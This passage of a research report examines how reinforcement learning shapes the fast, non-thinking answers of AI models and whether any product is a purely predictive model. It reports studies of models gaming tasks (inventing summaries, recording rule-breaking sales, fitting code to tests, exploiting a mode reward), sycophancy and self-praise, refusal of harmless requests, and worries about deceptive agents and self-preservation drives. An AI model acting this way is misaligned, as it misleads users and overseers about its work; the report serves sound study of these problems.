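| **OpenAI:** GPT-4o, as updated in April 2025 | RL on its responses, with several reward signals that included user ratings | RL directly shaped answers given without thinking | The primary signal and the weight of each signal |
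| **OpenAI:** gpt-5-main, 2025 | A sycophancy score served as a reward in post-training the GPT-5 models | OpenAI applied this reward to the fast model | The other rewards used for the fast model |
| **OpenAI:** GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Nothing in the training section | RL in the model or its teacher, since it can reason at high effort | How its training differed from that of GPT-5.5 Thinking |
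| **OpenAI:** the chat versions of GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2 Sol, late 2026 | The first GPT-6 Sol and Luna had training similar to Astra's, which included RL | The chat versions also had RL | What OpenAI changed to suit them to conversation |
| **Anthropic:** Claude Haiku 5.5, late 2026 | RL in the Claude 3 family and in Claude 3.7 Sonnet | RL shaped the weights that answer when thinking is off | Haiku 5.5's own recipe, and whether Anthropic rewarded its non-thinking answers |
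| **Google:** Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Flash-Lite line, late 2026 | RL in the Gemini 2.5 family, with distillation for the smaller models | Later Flash models had both | Whether Google kept this recipe, and what training the teachers had |

The evidence is strongest for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and weaker for all the models now on sale. The inferences about Anthropic and Google assume that the companies haven't abandoned a method they had been expanding. It is safe to assume they still use RL, but that is weak evidence of how much it affects the fast answers.

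### Which model answered?

A user of ChatGPT often can't tell which of these models wrote a reply. When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT presented it under a single name, and a router chose between the fast model and the reasoning model for each request. According to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's document, the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit instruction in the prompt. So "What is the capital of Peru?" would normally go to gpt-5-main, while a request to think hard about a proof would go to gpt-5-thinking. Once users reached their usage limits, smaller versions handled their remaining requests.

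The router also kept learning from the behaviour of real users, so feedback could affect which model answered a question, in addition to any effect it had on that model's training.

In August 2026, OpenAI gave paying users a slider with five levels of reasoning and free users a "Think" button for harder questions. The Decoder doubted that the slider would help much, because people had largely ignored the earlier menu for choosing a model. Android Authority's *OpenAI just made ChatGPT’s latest model more accessible to non-paying users* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol can also adapt its reasoning to the query automatically. This differs from routing, because the model keeps the same weights when it adjusts its effort, whereas a router may send the query to weights with a different training history.

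The style of an answer used to be a clue to whether the model had reasoned before replying, but OpenAI has since made the tone of Instant and Thinking more consistent so that moving between them doesn't feel like switching models (MacRumors, 2026). Speed is also a less reliable clue now, because GPT-6 can begin its answer while it is still thinking or using tools and add further findings later. A reply that starts immediately may therefore come from a model that is reasoning at length.

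Even a setting with a fixed name can use different models for different users. In October, OpenAI warned that the default presets in ChatGPT Work might give some subscribers GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort and others GPT-6.1 Sol at a lighter effort. The API is better for comparing fast and slow answers because users specify the model in each request and can set the effort.

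## How much RL-trained behaviour remains when thinking is off?

With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Pro loses most of its skill at contest mathematics but keeps most of its skill at repairing software and using tools. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning (RL) to train specialists in all of these areas, so switching thinking off doesn't remove everything that RL helped to build. *DeepSeek-V4* gives these scores for the preview version's three modes:

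| Benchmark | Non-think | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 (contest mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 35.3 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
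| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 46.3 | 49.0 | 51.8 |

Without thinking, the model gets a third of its Max score on HMMT, but 91% of it on SWE-bench Verified and 87% on Terminal Bench. This is probably because an agent can also work in steps by running a command, reading the result and trying again. The growing record of commands and results can partly replace the written reasoning used in mathematics. DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps in its coding-agent tests.

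The test conditions may exaggerate the drop in mathematics. On the reasoning tests, DeepSeek gave Non-think only 8K tokens of context, far less than the thinking modes, yet its prompt for mathematics problems asked the model to reason step by step. A Non-think answer can therefore contain a lot of working, and could hit the limit before it reached a result. The smaller V4-Flash also beats V4-Pro in this mode, with 40.8 on HMMT, although it scores slightly lower than V4-Pro with thinking on. That would be odd if the score measured only mathematical ability, so perhaps the two models differ in how much working they fit into an answer.

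These scores don't isolate the effect of RL because all three columns come from the same weights, which DeepSeek trained to copy RL-trained specialists. To measure what RL contributed, DeepSeek would have to train a version without it and test that version with thinking on and off. The closest comparison it offers is with the base model, which scored 73.5 on MMLU-Pro with five examples in the prompt, compared with 82.9 for Non-think. But the two models differ by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), RL and distillation, and DeepSeek's base-model results include no agent benchmarks. The drop from Max to Non-think shows how much written reasoning helps a model that has already had this training.

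### Reasoning that leaks into fast answers

Hybrid models still do some reasoning when a user turns thinking off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B with an empty think block and counted reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which usually mean a model is checking or revising its work. They compared it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. Each cell gives the accuracy, the average answer length and the total number of reflection words in all the answers.

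| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 59.9%; 703 tokens; 0 | 82.9%; 958 tokens; 646 | 92.8%; 4,384 tokens; 83,703 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7%; 1,729 tokens; 0 | 24.0%; 4,062 tokens; 184 | 63.3%; 11,395 tokens; 12,184 |
| GPQA | 30.2%; 775 tokens; 0 | 47.9%; 1,365 tokens; 616 | 59.1%; 7,451 tokens; 66,152 |

The team also had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, classify the answers. An answer counted as "implicit reasoning" if its think block was empty but its visible text contained a chain of thought or some reflection. GPT-OSS-20B put 92–98% of Qwen3-8B's fast answers in this class, depending on the test. The range across the 4B, 8B and 14B models was 92–100%.

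That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because a solution that shows its steps counts as implicit reasoning, and most people would expect the answer to a mathematics problem to show steps. The judge classified only Qwen3 models' solutions, so we don't know whether it would have classified Qwen2.5's the same way. However, turning thinking off removed at least 98% of the reflection words on every test.

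The comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct doesn't isolate the effect of RL either. Wang and colleagues call it a "pure no-think baseline", but that term describes how the model answers, and Alibaba may still have trained it with RL. The two models also come from different generations and had different pretraining. Any of these factors could account for part of the 23-point gap on MATH500.

A second experiment controls for more of these differences. The team fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 80,000 examples each. (The paper names the base model as the starting point in one place and the Instruct model in another.) One copy was trained only on reasoned answers, one only on direct answers, and the hybrid on a 5:4 mixture of the two. On MATH500 with thinking off, the hybrid scored 77.4% and wrote 2,971 tokens per answer, while the direct-only copy scored 53.1% and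 wrote 430. The hybrid used about 60% as many reflection words with thinking off as with it on, so turning thinking off had limited effect on this test. On AIME 2024, the leakage of reasoning into direct answers almost disappeared. The hybrid scored 5% with 854 tokens per answer and a single reflection word in all its answers, while the direct-only copy scored 2.3% with 583 tokens.

This fine-tuning used imitation, with no RL. But DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through RL, had written the reasoned answers. So the student learned a habit in its slow mode by copying an RL-trained teacher, and the habit then spread to its fast mode.

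Developers can reduce the leakage. The fast answers became shorter when the training set was larger, when it contained a moderately higher share of direct answers, and when the two modes learned from different questions. Teaching reasoning first and mixing in direct answers afterwards also helped. Alibaba used this order for its flagship Qwen3 models. Combining this order with a larger training set cut the reflection words in fast MATH500 answers from 5,917 to 522 and the average length from 1,086 tokens to 586, without reducing accuracy. On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, the same method halved the length, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%, evidently because some of the leaked reasoning had been producing correct answers.

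### Where a gain in the fast mode comes from

RL on fast answers can increase the leakage. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models of three sizes with thinking off. They wanted to know whether the models learned new ways to solve problems or went back to the reasoning they already did in thinking mode. The models trained on maths problems, and the reward depended only on the final answer.

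On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, Qwen3-8B's accuracy with thinking off rose from 0.17 to 0.43 after training. The original model scored 0.74 with thinking on. With thinking off, the average answer grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and the average number of reflection words per answer rose from 1.3 to 13. The team also used the original model to calculate how probable each answer's text was as the contents of a think block and as a reply after an empty think block. By this measure, an answer from the trained model looked more like thinking than an answer from the original model with thinking off in 94% of comparisons.

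The model's internal activity moved in the same direction. Let h be the average activity at a middle layer while a model reads a fixed set of answers. Then

v = h(original model, thinking) − h(original model, non-thinking),

δ = h(trained model, non-thinking) − h(original model, non-thinking),

α = ⟨δ, v⟩ / ‖v‖².

Here v is the difference that thinking mode makes, and δ is the difference that RL made. The number α is how far RL moved the model along the line from non-thinking to thinking, where 0 means no movement and 1 means the whole way. It reached 0.56 in the 8B model, 0.40 in the 4B and 0.21 in the 1.7B.

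Zhu and colleagues intervened on the 8B model's weights, activations and attention heads to test whether its accuracy gain came from its thinking mode, since a trained model could come to resemble that mode without gaining accuracy from it.

They also amplified the change RL had made to the weights. With thinking still off and no further training, they ran the model with weights W₀ + cΔW for several values of c, where W₀ is the original set of weights and ΔW is the change after 67 training steps.

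| c | Accuracy | Average length | Answers with a closing think tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 7,700 tokens | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 10,500 tokens | 6% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 14,200 tokens | 19% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 19,200 tokens | 51% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 24,700 tokens | 54% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 28,400 tokens | 41% |

With thinking off, the template already supplies the closing tag, and the original model never wrote another in 1,260 answers. The exaggerated models often did, typically 91% of the way through the answer, compared with 92% in thinking mode. No reward had ever depended on this tag, so the best explanation is that the update was switching the old thinking routine back on.

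Accuracy came close to the 0.74 of thinking mode but never passed it, and beyond c = 3 many answers hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens. Scaling up the change after only 15 training steps also raised accuracy. Unscaled, that change gave an accuracy of 0.19, hardly better than at the start, but multiplied by 7 it gave 0.68. The team chose these values of c on the same 90 problems, so the peak accuracies are probably slightly too high.

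For the activations, the team first passed the same text through the original model in both modes and found eight directions at each layer that captured much of the difference. Then, while the trained model wrote its answers, they overwrote its activity in those eight directions with the original model's activity on the same tokens. Everything else that RL had changed stayed in place. Each model answered every problem twice, which makes 180 answers:

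| Model | Correct answers out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Original | 34 |
| Trained with RL | 74 |
| Trained, with the original's activity in the eight directions | 44 |
| Original, with the trained model's activity in the eight directions | 54 |

RL had added 40 correct answers, and the patch removed 30 of them, or 75% of the gain. The reverse patch gave the original model half of the gain without training it. When the team instead patched the eight directions in which activity varied most, the trained model lost only 22% of the gain, and patching eight random directions made almost no difference. The counts are too small to make the exact percentages reliable, but the difference between the patches' effects is large.

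The third intervention concerned attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The empty think block is the only signal that thinking is off, so its influence has to pass through these heads. The team blocked the 5% of heads that attend most to the block from attending to it. On fixed texts, this moved the original 8B model 78% of the way towards thinking mode, while doing the same to random heads moved it 3%. Some of the same heads also carried the effect of RL. Copying the output of a single head from the trained model into the original reproduced 44% of the shift that RL had caused. This last experiment measured internal activity, not accuracy, so it is weaker evidence about where the correct answers come from.

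Zhu and colleagues compared several answers to the same question and found that the correct ones looked slightly more like thinking than the wrong ones, by 3 percentile points on average. GRPO makes the correct answers more likely, so rewarding correctness also pushes the model towards the thinking style. One training step calculated from these answers raised α by 0.0075. When the team shuffled the credits among the answers to each question, α fell by 0.0022 instead.

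The study's largest model has 8 billion parameters, and all the tasks are mathematical. The team trained a low-rank add-on (LoRA) instead of all the weights, which may favour reusing what a model already has. A quarter of the gain also remained after the main patch. Within these limits, the study is good evidence that an empty think block suppresses a hybrid model's reasoning skills without erasing them, and that a modest amount of RL restores them.

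A badly designed reward can make the two modes nearly indistinguishable. AutoThink, a hybrid model from 2025, earned a higher reward for a correct answer in non-thinking mode than in thinking mode. The training software judged the mode by how the answer began, so the model earned the higher reward while still reasoning at length. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) reports that after AutoThink's first stage of training, its supposed non-thinking answers on AIME 2024 averaged 10,845 tokens, against 11,976 for its thinking answers.

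### Skills and dispositions

Contest mathematics and software repair are skills. A disposition is what a model tends to do when it could respond in several ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong or faking a result to pass a check. There is little reason to expect turning thinking off to weaken skills and dispositions equally, because a hard proof takes many steps that depend on each other, while agreeing with the user takes hardly any. OpenAI's GPT-4o had no thinking mode, yet its training rewards made it sycophantic.

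The most useful evidence on cheating comes from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026). Specification gaming means scoring well in a way that the developer or user didn't intend. The researchers built eight settings where this is possible. In one, the model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the program that grades the summaries checks only their format. A model games this task if it invents a summary for the missing article. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording sales that break the company's rules.

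The team compared four open-weight models with successors that had RL for reasoning, including DeepSeek V3 with R1 and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B. In every pair, the successor gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. OLMo 3 showed the smallest increase, which would be expected if copying passes on some of the tendency to game tasks, because its earlier version had already learned to reason by copying QwQ-32B and R1.

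Part of the increase in cheating reflects greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes failed to get far enough in a task to cheat. A non-reasoning model may also have had other kinds of RL. If so, the comparison measures only the effect of adding RL for reasoning, not the effect of all RL.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned. All six gamed their tasks more at high effort than at low effort, though the error bars overlap for three of them. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, could also run with no reasoning phase, and their gaming rates were then the highest or joint highest of any setting. The paper plots these rates but doesn't list them. Turning thinking off therefore didn't reduce gaming in these two models, and may have slightly increased it. One explanation is that such a model's first response is often the exploit,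 and some reasoning lets it revise that response.

Even with thinking off, the model probably still did some reasoning. The prompts in the coding and email settings told it to think before answering, which it could do in the visible text. The comparison also doesn't show how much RL contributed, because the model has the same weights with thinking on or off. Anthropic had already traced one such habit to RL in Sonnet 3.7, which wrote code to fit the tests.

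*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* has a more direct comparison for habits learned without thinking. It used GRPO to train two versions of Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, one that thinks before it answers and one that doesn't. It then measured how often their answers contained self-praise or ended with a hook to keep the user talking.

| Habit | Change during RL, non-thinking version | Change during RL, thinking version |
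|---|---|---|
| Ending with engagement bait | +0.176 | +0.232 |
| Self-praise | +0.114 | +0.217 |

Both habits grew in both versions, but more in the thinking version. When the researchers used a fake reward that was easy to exploit, the thinking version found the exploit sooner, but both ended close to the maximum. Because each version is compared with itself before RL, this is fairly clear evidence that a model can learn such habits from RL even when it answers immediately. However, the evidence comes from two separately trained versions of one small model, so it doesn't show what happens when a user turns thinking on or off in a hybrid model.

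The evidence on sycophancy is mixed. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) examined the probabilities for a model's first output token and found that the model leaned towards the user's stated view before writing anything. Reasoning sometimes strengthened that lean, sometimes removed it, and sometimes made a model sycophantic when it hadn't been at first. A model that answers immediately does no reasoning that could change its initial lean. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found no consistent relationship between the length of the reasoning and sycophantic answers in five models that reason about images. However, all five wrote reasoning chains, so the study doesn't show how they would answer without them.

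*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested four hybrid models with thinking on and off, though on a different weakness, judging sources. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and Qwen3-32B. In both modes, all four gave a source with specious numbers about as much influence as one with a plausible method. Thinking changed how much a source's presentation swayed the models, but not in a consistent direction. With thinking on, Sonnet and Opus gave sources with a plausible method 0.04 more weight on the study's measure of influence, Haiku gave all sources less weight, and Qwen gave sources with minimal presentation 0.14 less. The study shows that this flaw in judgement persists whether thinking is on or off, but doesn't trace it to RL.

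*Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's own tests, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests and that it refused more often with extended thinking on.

These results suggest that dispositions often remain when thinking is off, but they don't support a general estimate of how much remains. The largest gap in the evidence is goal-directed behaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that their settings leave out long coding tasks and computer use, where a model would have the most opportunity to pursue a goal over many steps. Outsiders can't make the comparison for some of the strongest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, because users can't turn thinking off.

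### Does RL add ability or bring it out?

Some researchers argue that RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly brings out abilities that the base model already had. If they are right, a model without RL would have nearly the same abilities, so it would matter much less whether a fast model had been trained with it.

Their main evidence is a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

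pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a low p can still have a high pass@k. Suppose a test has only two problems, and RL makes a model much better at one but leads it to abandon the approach that occasionally solved the other. With invented numbers:

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem 1 per attempt | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of solving problem 2 per attempt | 2% | 0% |
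| Average pass@1 | 3.5% | 30% |
| Average pass@64 | 84% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt and worse over 64. Zhu and colleagues summarise several real results that point this way. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models don't exceed their base models in pass@k, which must refer to large k, since RL clearly improves single attempts. Other teams achieved most of RL's gain on Qwen models with one training example, or even with random rewards, which can't have taught the models any mathematics. Alibaba's own experiment also fits, since RL left Qwen3-8B's pass@64 on AIME unchanged.

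The case is weaker than it looks, partly because so much of the evidence comes from Qwen. OctoThinker suggests that mid-training had prepared Qwen for RL far better than it had Llama. RL may need to add little to a model already trained on a great deal of worked reasoning, but that wouldn't be true of every base model.

Pass@k can also give credit for luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of getting at least one right answer in 1,024 attempts at a problem. A base model that scores well at very large k may therefore be guessing on some problems, or reaching the right number through bad reasoning. This is much less of a problem at small k.

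Other work suggests that RL can teach a model new abilities. ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, claims in its subtitle that prolonged RL "expands reasoning boundaries". In the synthetic experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, RL improved the teacher on longer problems than any it had seen in pretraining. One can still call this bringing out an existing ability, since the model already knew the individual operations. The dispute is partly about words, because if a model solves a problem once in ten thousand attempts, it is hard to say whether RL that makes it succeed every time has taught it something new.

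The leakage study doesn't settle the matter either. Its finding that RL reawakens existing reasoning comes from released Qwen3 models, which had already learned to reason by copying RL-trained teachers. It therefore doesn't show that the reasoning was present after pretraining.

Even if the objection is entirely right about ability, RL would still change the product, because a user gets one answer, not the best of 64. Picking the best requires a way to check the answers, such as a unit test or a known result. No such check exists when a user asks a question like "will this policy work?", so the model's default answer is what matters.

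Dispositions are defaults of this kind. A base model can already flatter a user or fake a test result, because its training data contains many examples of both. RL can make either behaviour common without having to teach it. In the earlier business-plan example, the raters' rewards made flattery the model's usual answer, though it was already able to flatter.

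## Is any current product a precedent for a predictor-only model?

Some people want a model whose default answers come from the text it learned to predict, not from what earned a reward. That requires a predictor-only model. Judging by their developers' disclosures, none of the fast models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot is one. Base models come closer, and so did GPT-3, which OpenAI began selling in 2020 without any post-training. The two most detailed proposals for a predictor-only model disagree about what training is allowed, so whether base models or GPT-3 would count depends on the proposal.

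### Predicting what people would write

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats an ordinary pretrained language model as a predictor of what a "camera" would record, where the camera is the whole process that collected and filtered the training text. A prompt works as an observation, from which the model infers what sort of world would contain such a text and predicts how the text continues. A user could supply the opening of a research project and ask for the results a year later. To answer well, the model would have to predict the work done in between.

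The plan is safe only if the model gives the best prediction at each step and never chooses an output for its later effects. Hubinger and colleagues think this goal is easier to train into a model than most, because a model that already understands the world needs little extra information to represent "predict the next observation". The goal "satisfy human preferences" stays complicated however much the model knows.

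They also want the model to predict only humans, because a prompt that asks for brilliant research might otherwise lead it to predict the output of an AI, possibly a malicious one. This restriction limits the model to roughly what a group of very able people could achieve in, say, five years. Another drawback is that a model that predicts a human assistant will claim to be human when asked.

### Scientist AI

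The other proposal comes from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025. The group's *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI" whose training objective doesn't depend on real-world interactions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalized the proposal.

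The Predictor in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true, rather than continuing text. In one of the paper's examples, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05.

Before training, software sorts the data into two kinds of record, a step called contextualization. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven results become factual statements. Nearly everything else becomes a record of what a particular source said at a particular time. If thousands of web pages say that the Earth is flat, the Predictor learns that they do. It treats whether the Earth is flat as a hidden variable and estimates the probability from all the evidence.

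The target of training is the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

the probability of statement y in context x after updating a broad prior P₀ on the fixed dataset Dₙ. The training loss must be zero only when the Predictor's answers equal this posterior. Nothing in training may favour a Predictor because of what its answers would cause once people use them. That rule, consequence invariance, also covers the choice between saved versions of a model. A company that never ran any RL but released whichever of five checkpoints its users liked best would break it. Developers may record what happened after a release, but only as ordinary data for a later training run.

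Bengio and colleagues then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss, before training has favoured some over others. C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If, for illustration, R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, and random errors seldom fit together. The case for a small C is that training contains no signal that points towards harm.

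Nobody has measured those two numbers in a working system, so the bound is only as good as the arguments for them. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about C. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and they worry that a deceptive agent might be about as simple to encode as an honest predictor. If so, training could multiply a tiny share enormously even if it doesn't reward consequences. They still consider prediction the easiest goal to get right.

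### Where the proposals disagree

The two proposals differ most in their starting point. Hubinger and colleagues want to use a pretrained language model, while Bengio and colleagues begin their Predictor from random weights because they worry that a model trained to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. A base model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is therefore a candidate under the first proposal but not under the second. Bengio and colleagues would still accept experiments that retrain an existing language model by their method as evidence about how well the method works.

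They also differ on supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Hubinger and colleagues consider it "basically fine" when the examples resemble pretraining data. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, that instruction tuning can easily make a text predictor goal-directed.

The 2023 paper leaves open whether a model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) remains a predictor. Its "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" holds that RLHF merely picks out one of the pretrained model's possible predictions, much as a prompt would. Hubinger and colleagues find this plausible but uncertain. RL might instead lead the model to choose its own outputs using the machinery it uses to predict goal-seeking people. LawZero's overview rules out standard RL for the component that estimates probabilities. It is less strict about a second component, which generates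 hypotheses and arguments, because the estimator checks that component's work.

### LawZero's progress

Scientist AI is still a research project. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but don't give a finished algorithm, and Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) stresses that the safety case rests on assumptions and doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components.

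Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Their first use will be as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's action could cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff at the time and hadn't settled on an eventual product. One executive thought it might be a new model to rival ChatGPT and Claude, or a method that other companies build into their own models.

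### A ladder of training histories

The table lists kinds of training from pure prediction to those furthest from it. Each model appears beside one kind it is known to have had, though most have also had others. Neither proposal mentions every kind, so some verdicts are inferences from the proposals' rules.

| Kind of training | Example | Acceptable to Hubinger and colleagues? | Acceptable for Scientist AI's Predictor? |
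|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction on human text | GPT-3 | Yes, as the starting point | Only with contextualized data and new weights |
| Mid-training on agent transcripts or AI-written text | Kimi-K2-Base (AI-rewritten text in pretraining) | The method is, but the model may learn to predict AIs | Only as records of what an AI wrote |
| SFT on human examples | OpenAI's davinci-instruct-beta | Mostly | No |
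| SFT on outputs of RL-trained models | The SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 | Doubtful, because the model learns to predict AIs | No |
| Preference tuning without an RL loop | Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | Unresolved, as for RLHF | No |
| RLHF | GPT-4.5 | Unresolved | No |
| RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Qwen3-32B | Unresolved | Not in its usual form |
| RL on long tool-using tasks | Kimi-K2-Instruct | Not if it produces an agent | No |

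A chat model trained without an algorithm called RL isn't necessarily a predictor-only model. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes fine-tuning on whichever of several sampled answers a reward model scored highest, followed by DPO. Meta chose this method over more complex RL algorithms, so Llama 3.1 Instruct could be called a non-RL chat model. But Hubinger and colleagues treat fine-tuning on outputs selected for high reward as essentially the same as an RL update, because the selected data no longer represents anything a camera would have recorded.

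RLVR might look compatible with Scientist AI. Whether an answer to a mathematics problem matches a known solution is a fact about a fixed dataset, not a consequence of anyone using the answer. The trouble lies in the training target. Suppose a model meets many questions that look alike to it, and answer A is right for 70% of them and B for the rest. If the model says A with probability a, its expected reward is

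0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a,

which is highest when a = 1. Training to predict the answers instead maximises

0.7 log a + 0.3 log(1 − a),

which is highest when a = 0.7. The ordinary correctness reward thus teaches the model to say A every time, and the 30% chance of B disappears from its answers. Bengio and colleagues require a loss that keeps it.

### Base weights

DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, and published the base model alongside the finished one. Moonshot also published both versions of K2. In its launch post, *Kimi K2*, Moonshot offers the base version to "researchers and builders who want full control for fine-tuning" and recommends the Instruct version for chat. Both base models are capable and have had no post-training, but neither company offers its base model as an advice service. A customer who wanted advice from one would have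 to run a model with a trillion or more parameters, learn to write prompts whose most likely continuation is good advice, and check the results without a vendor's support.

A further difficulty is that base models can pick up the effects of RL from their training text, even though they have no RL step of their own. Moonshot had a language model rewrite some of K2's pretraining text, and any recent collection of web pages probably includes a lot written by chatbots. A base model asked to continue a policy memo may therefore predict the memo a chatbot would have written, including habits the chatbot learned through RL. Mid-training on agent transcripts would add examples of AIs pursuing goals with tools.

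This matters less if the model can identify who wrote each text. A prompt could specify a human author and a date before chatbots became common, though the model might not treat these details as true. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a web address in the data is only another observation, which someone could have faked. Scientist AI builds the distinction into the training data, which requires labeling all of it.

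### The predictor that OpenAI used to sell

The best commercial precedent is the interface to GPT-3 that OpenAI opened in 2020, which took in text and returned a continuation. The largest version, davinci, was a base model trained mostly on text from before much of the web was generated by language models. OpenAI also sold davinci-instruct-beta, which it had fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It retired both models in January 2024. A later base model, davinci-002, remained available for completions, but in September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would shut down that model a year later.

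OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (2022) explains why the company moved on from untuned models. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is strong evidence that people found a raw predictor inconvenient, but much weaker evidence about the quality of its judgement, because the raters were judging the kind of thing RLHF had trained the smaller model to do well.

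GPT-3 shows that a company can find customers for a predictor. But it was far less capable than today's models, and OpenAI sold it to developers as a general tool, so its history is weak evidence of how a modern predictor would do as an adviser.

### GPT-4.5 and other near misses

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with RLHF as well as pretraining, although the model is sometimes taken for a modern GPT-3 because OpenAI presented it as an advance in pretraining. The system card also describes new techniques for training larger models on data derived from smaller ones, so GPT-4.5 learned partly from other models' outputs.

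In April 2025, less than seven weeks after launching GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that developers would lose access to it in July because GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many tasks at much lower cost and with less delay. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens, and GPT-4.1 cost $2. The withdrawal is evidence about the cost of running a very large model. OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-4.5 for being too much like a predictor, and RL had shaped both models.

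Specialist advice services are a natural place to look for a model without RL, because their customers want sound judgement more than charm. Thomson Reuters, which sells information to lawyers and accountants, built its Thomson-1.0 models by further mid-training and post-training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B. Unless it started from base weights, its models inherited whatever post-training Alibaba had done. No supported advice service on sale in 2026 has turned up whose model had only SFT on human examples, though a small one could easily escape notice.

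### What the market does and doesn't tell us

Fast tiers show that customers will pay for quick, cheap answers and that one developer can sell several behaviours, sometimes from the same weights. A company could therefore plausibly sell a predictor alongside its chat models. But Claude Haiku 5.5 with thinking turned off is still trained with RL, so its sales are not evidence of demand for a model without RL.

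An instant model's safety and usefulness are also evidence about models trained with rewards, not about predictors. A year of good advice without incident would count in favour of a reward-trained model, and flattering users, as GPT-4o did, doesn't count against predictors.

The lack of a predictor-only product doesn't show that one can't work. Developers have had good commercial reasons to use RL, which makes models better at software repair, following instructions and other things customers test before they buy. They have had little reason to find out how good a model they could make without it. Trying may take only modest resources for anyone who starts from published weights. Thomson Reuters took three months, with a team of at most three dozen engineers and scientists and no more than 368 GPUs at a time. A similar team should be able to fine-tune a base model only on human-written examples,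 though the result might not be worth buying.

It is harder to say how much ability a predictor would give up. In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues argued that most of a model's capability came from pretraining, which used the vast majority of the computing power. That argument is much weaker now that Google and others have moved more of their computing power into RL. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training data retains all the information needed for next-word prediction, so a good Predictor could in principle predict the next word as well as a language model does. They haven't tested this, and even a Predictor that matched a base model might be less capable than products trained with RL.

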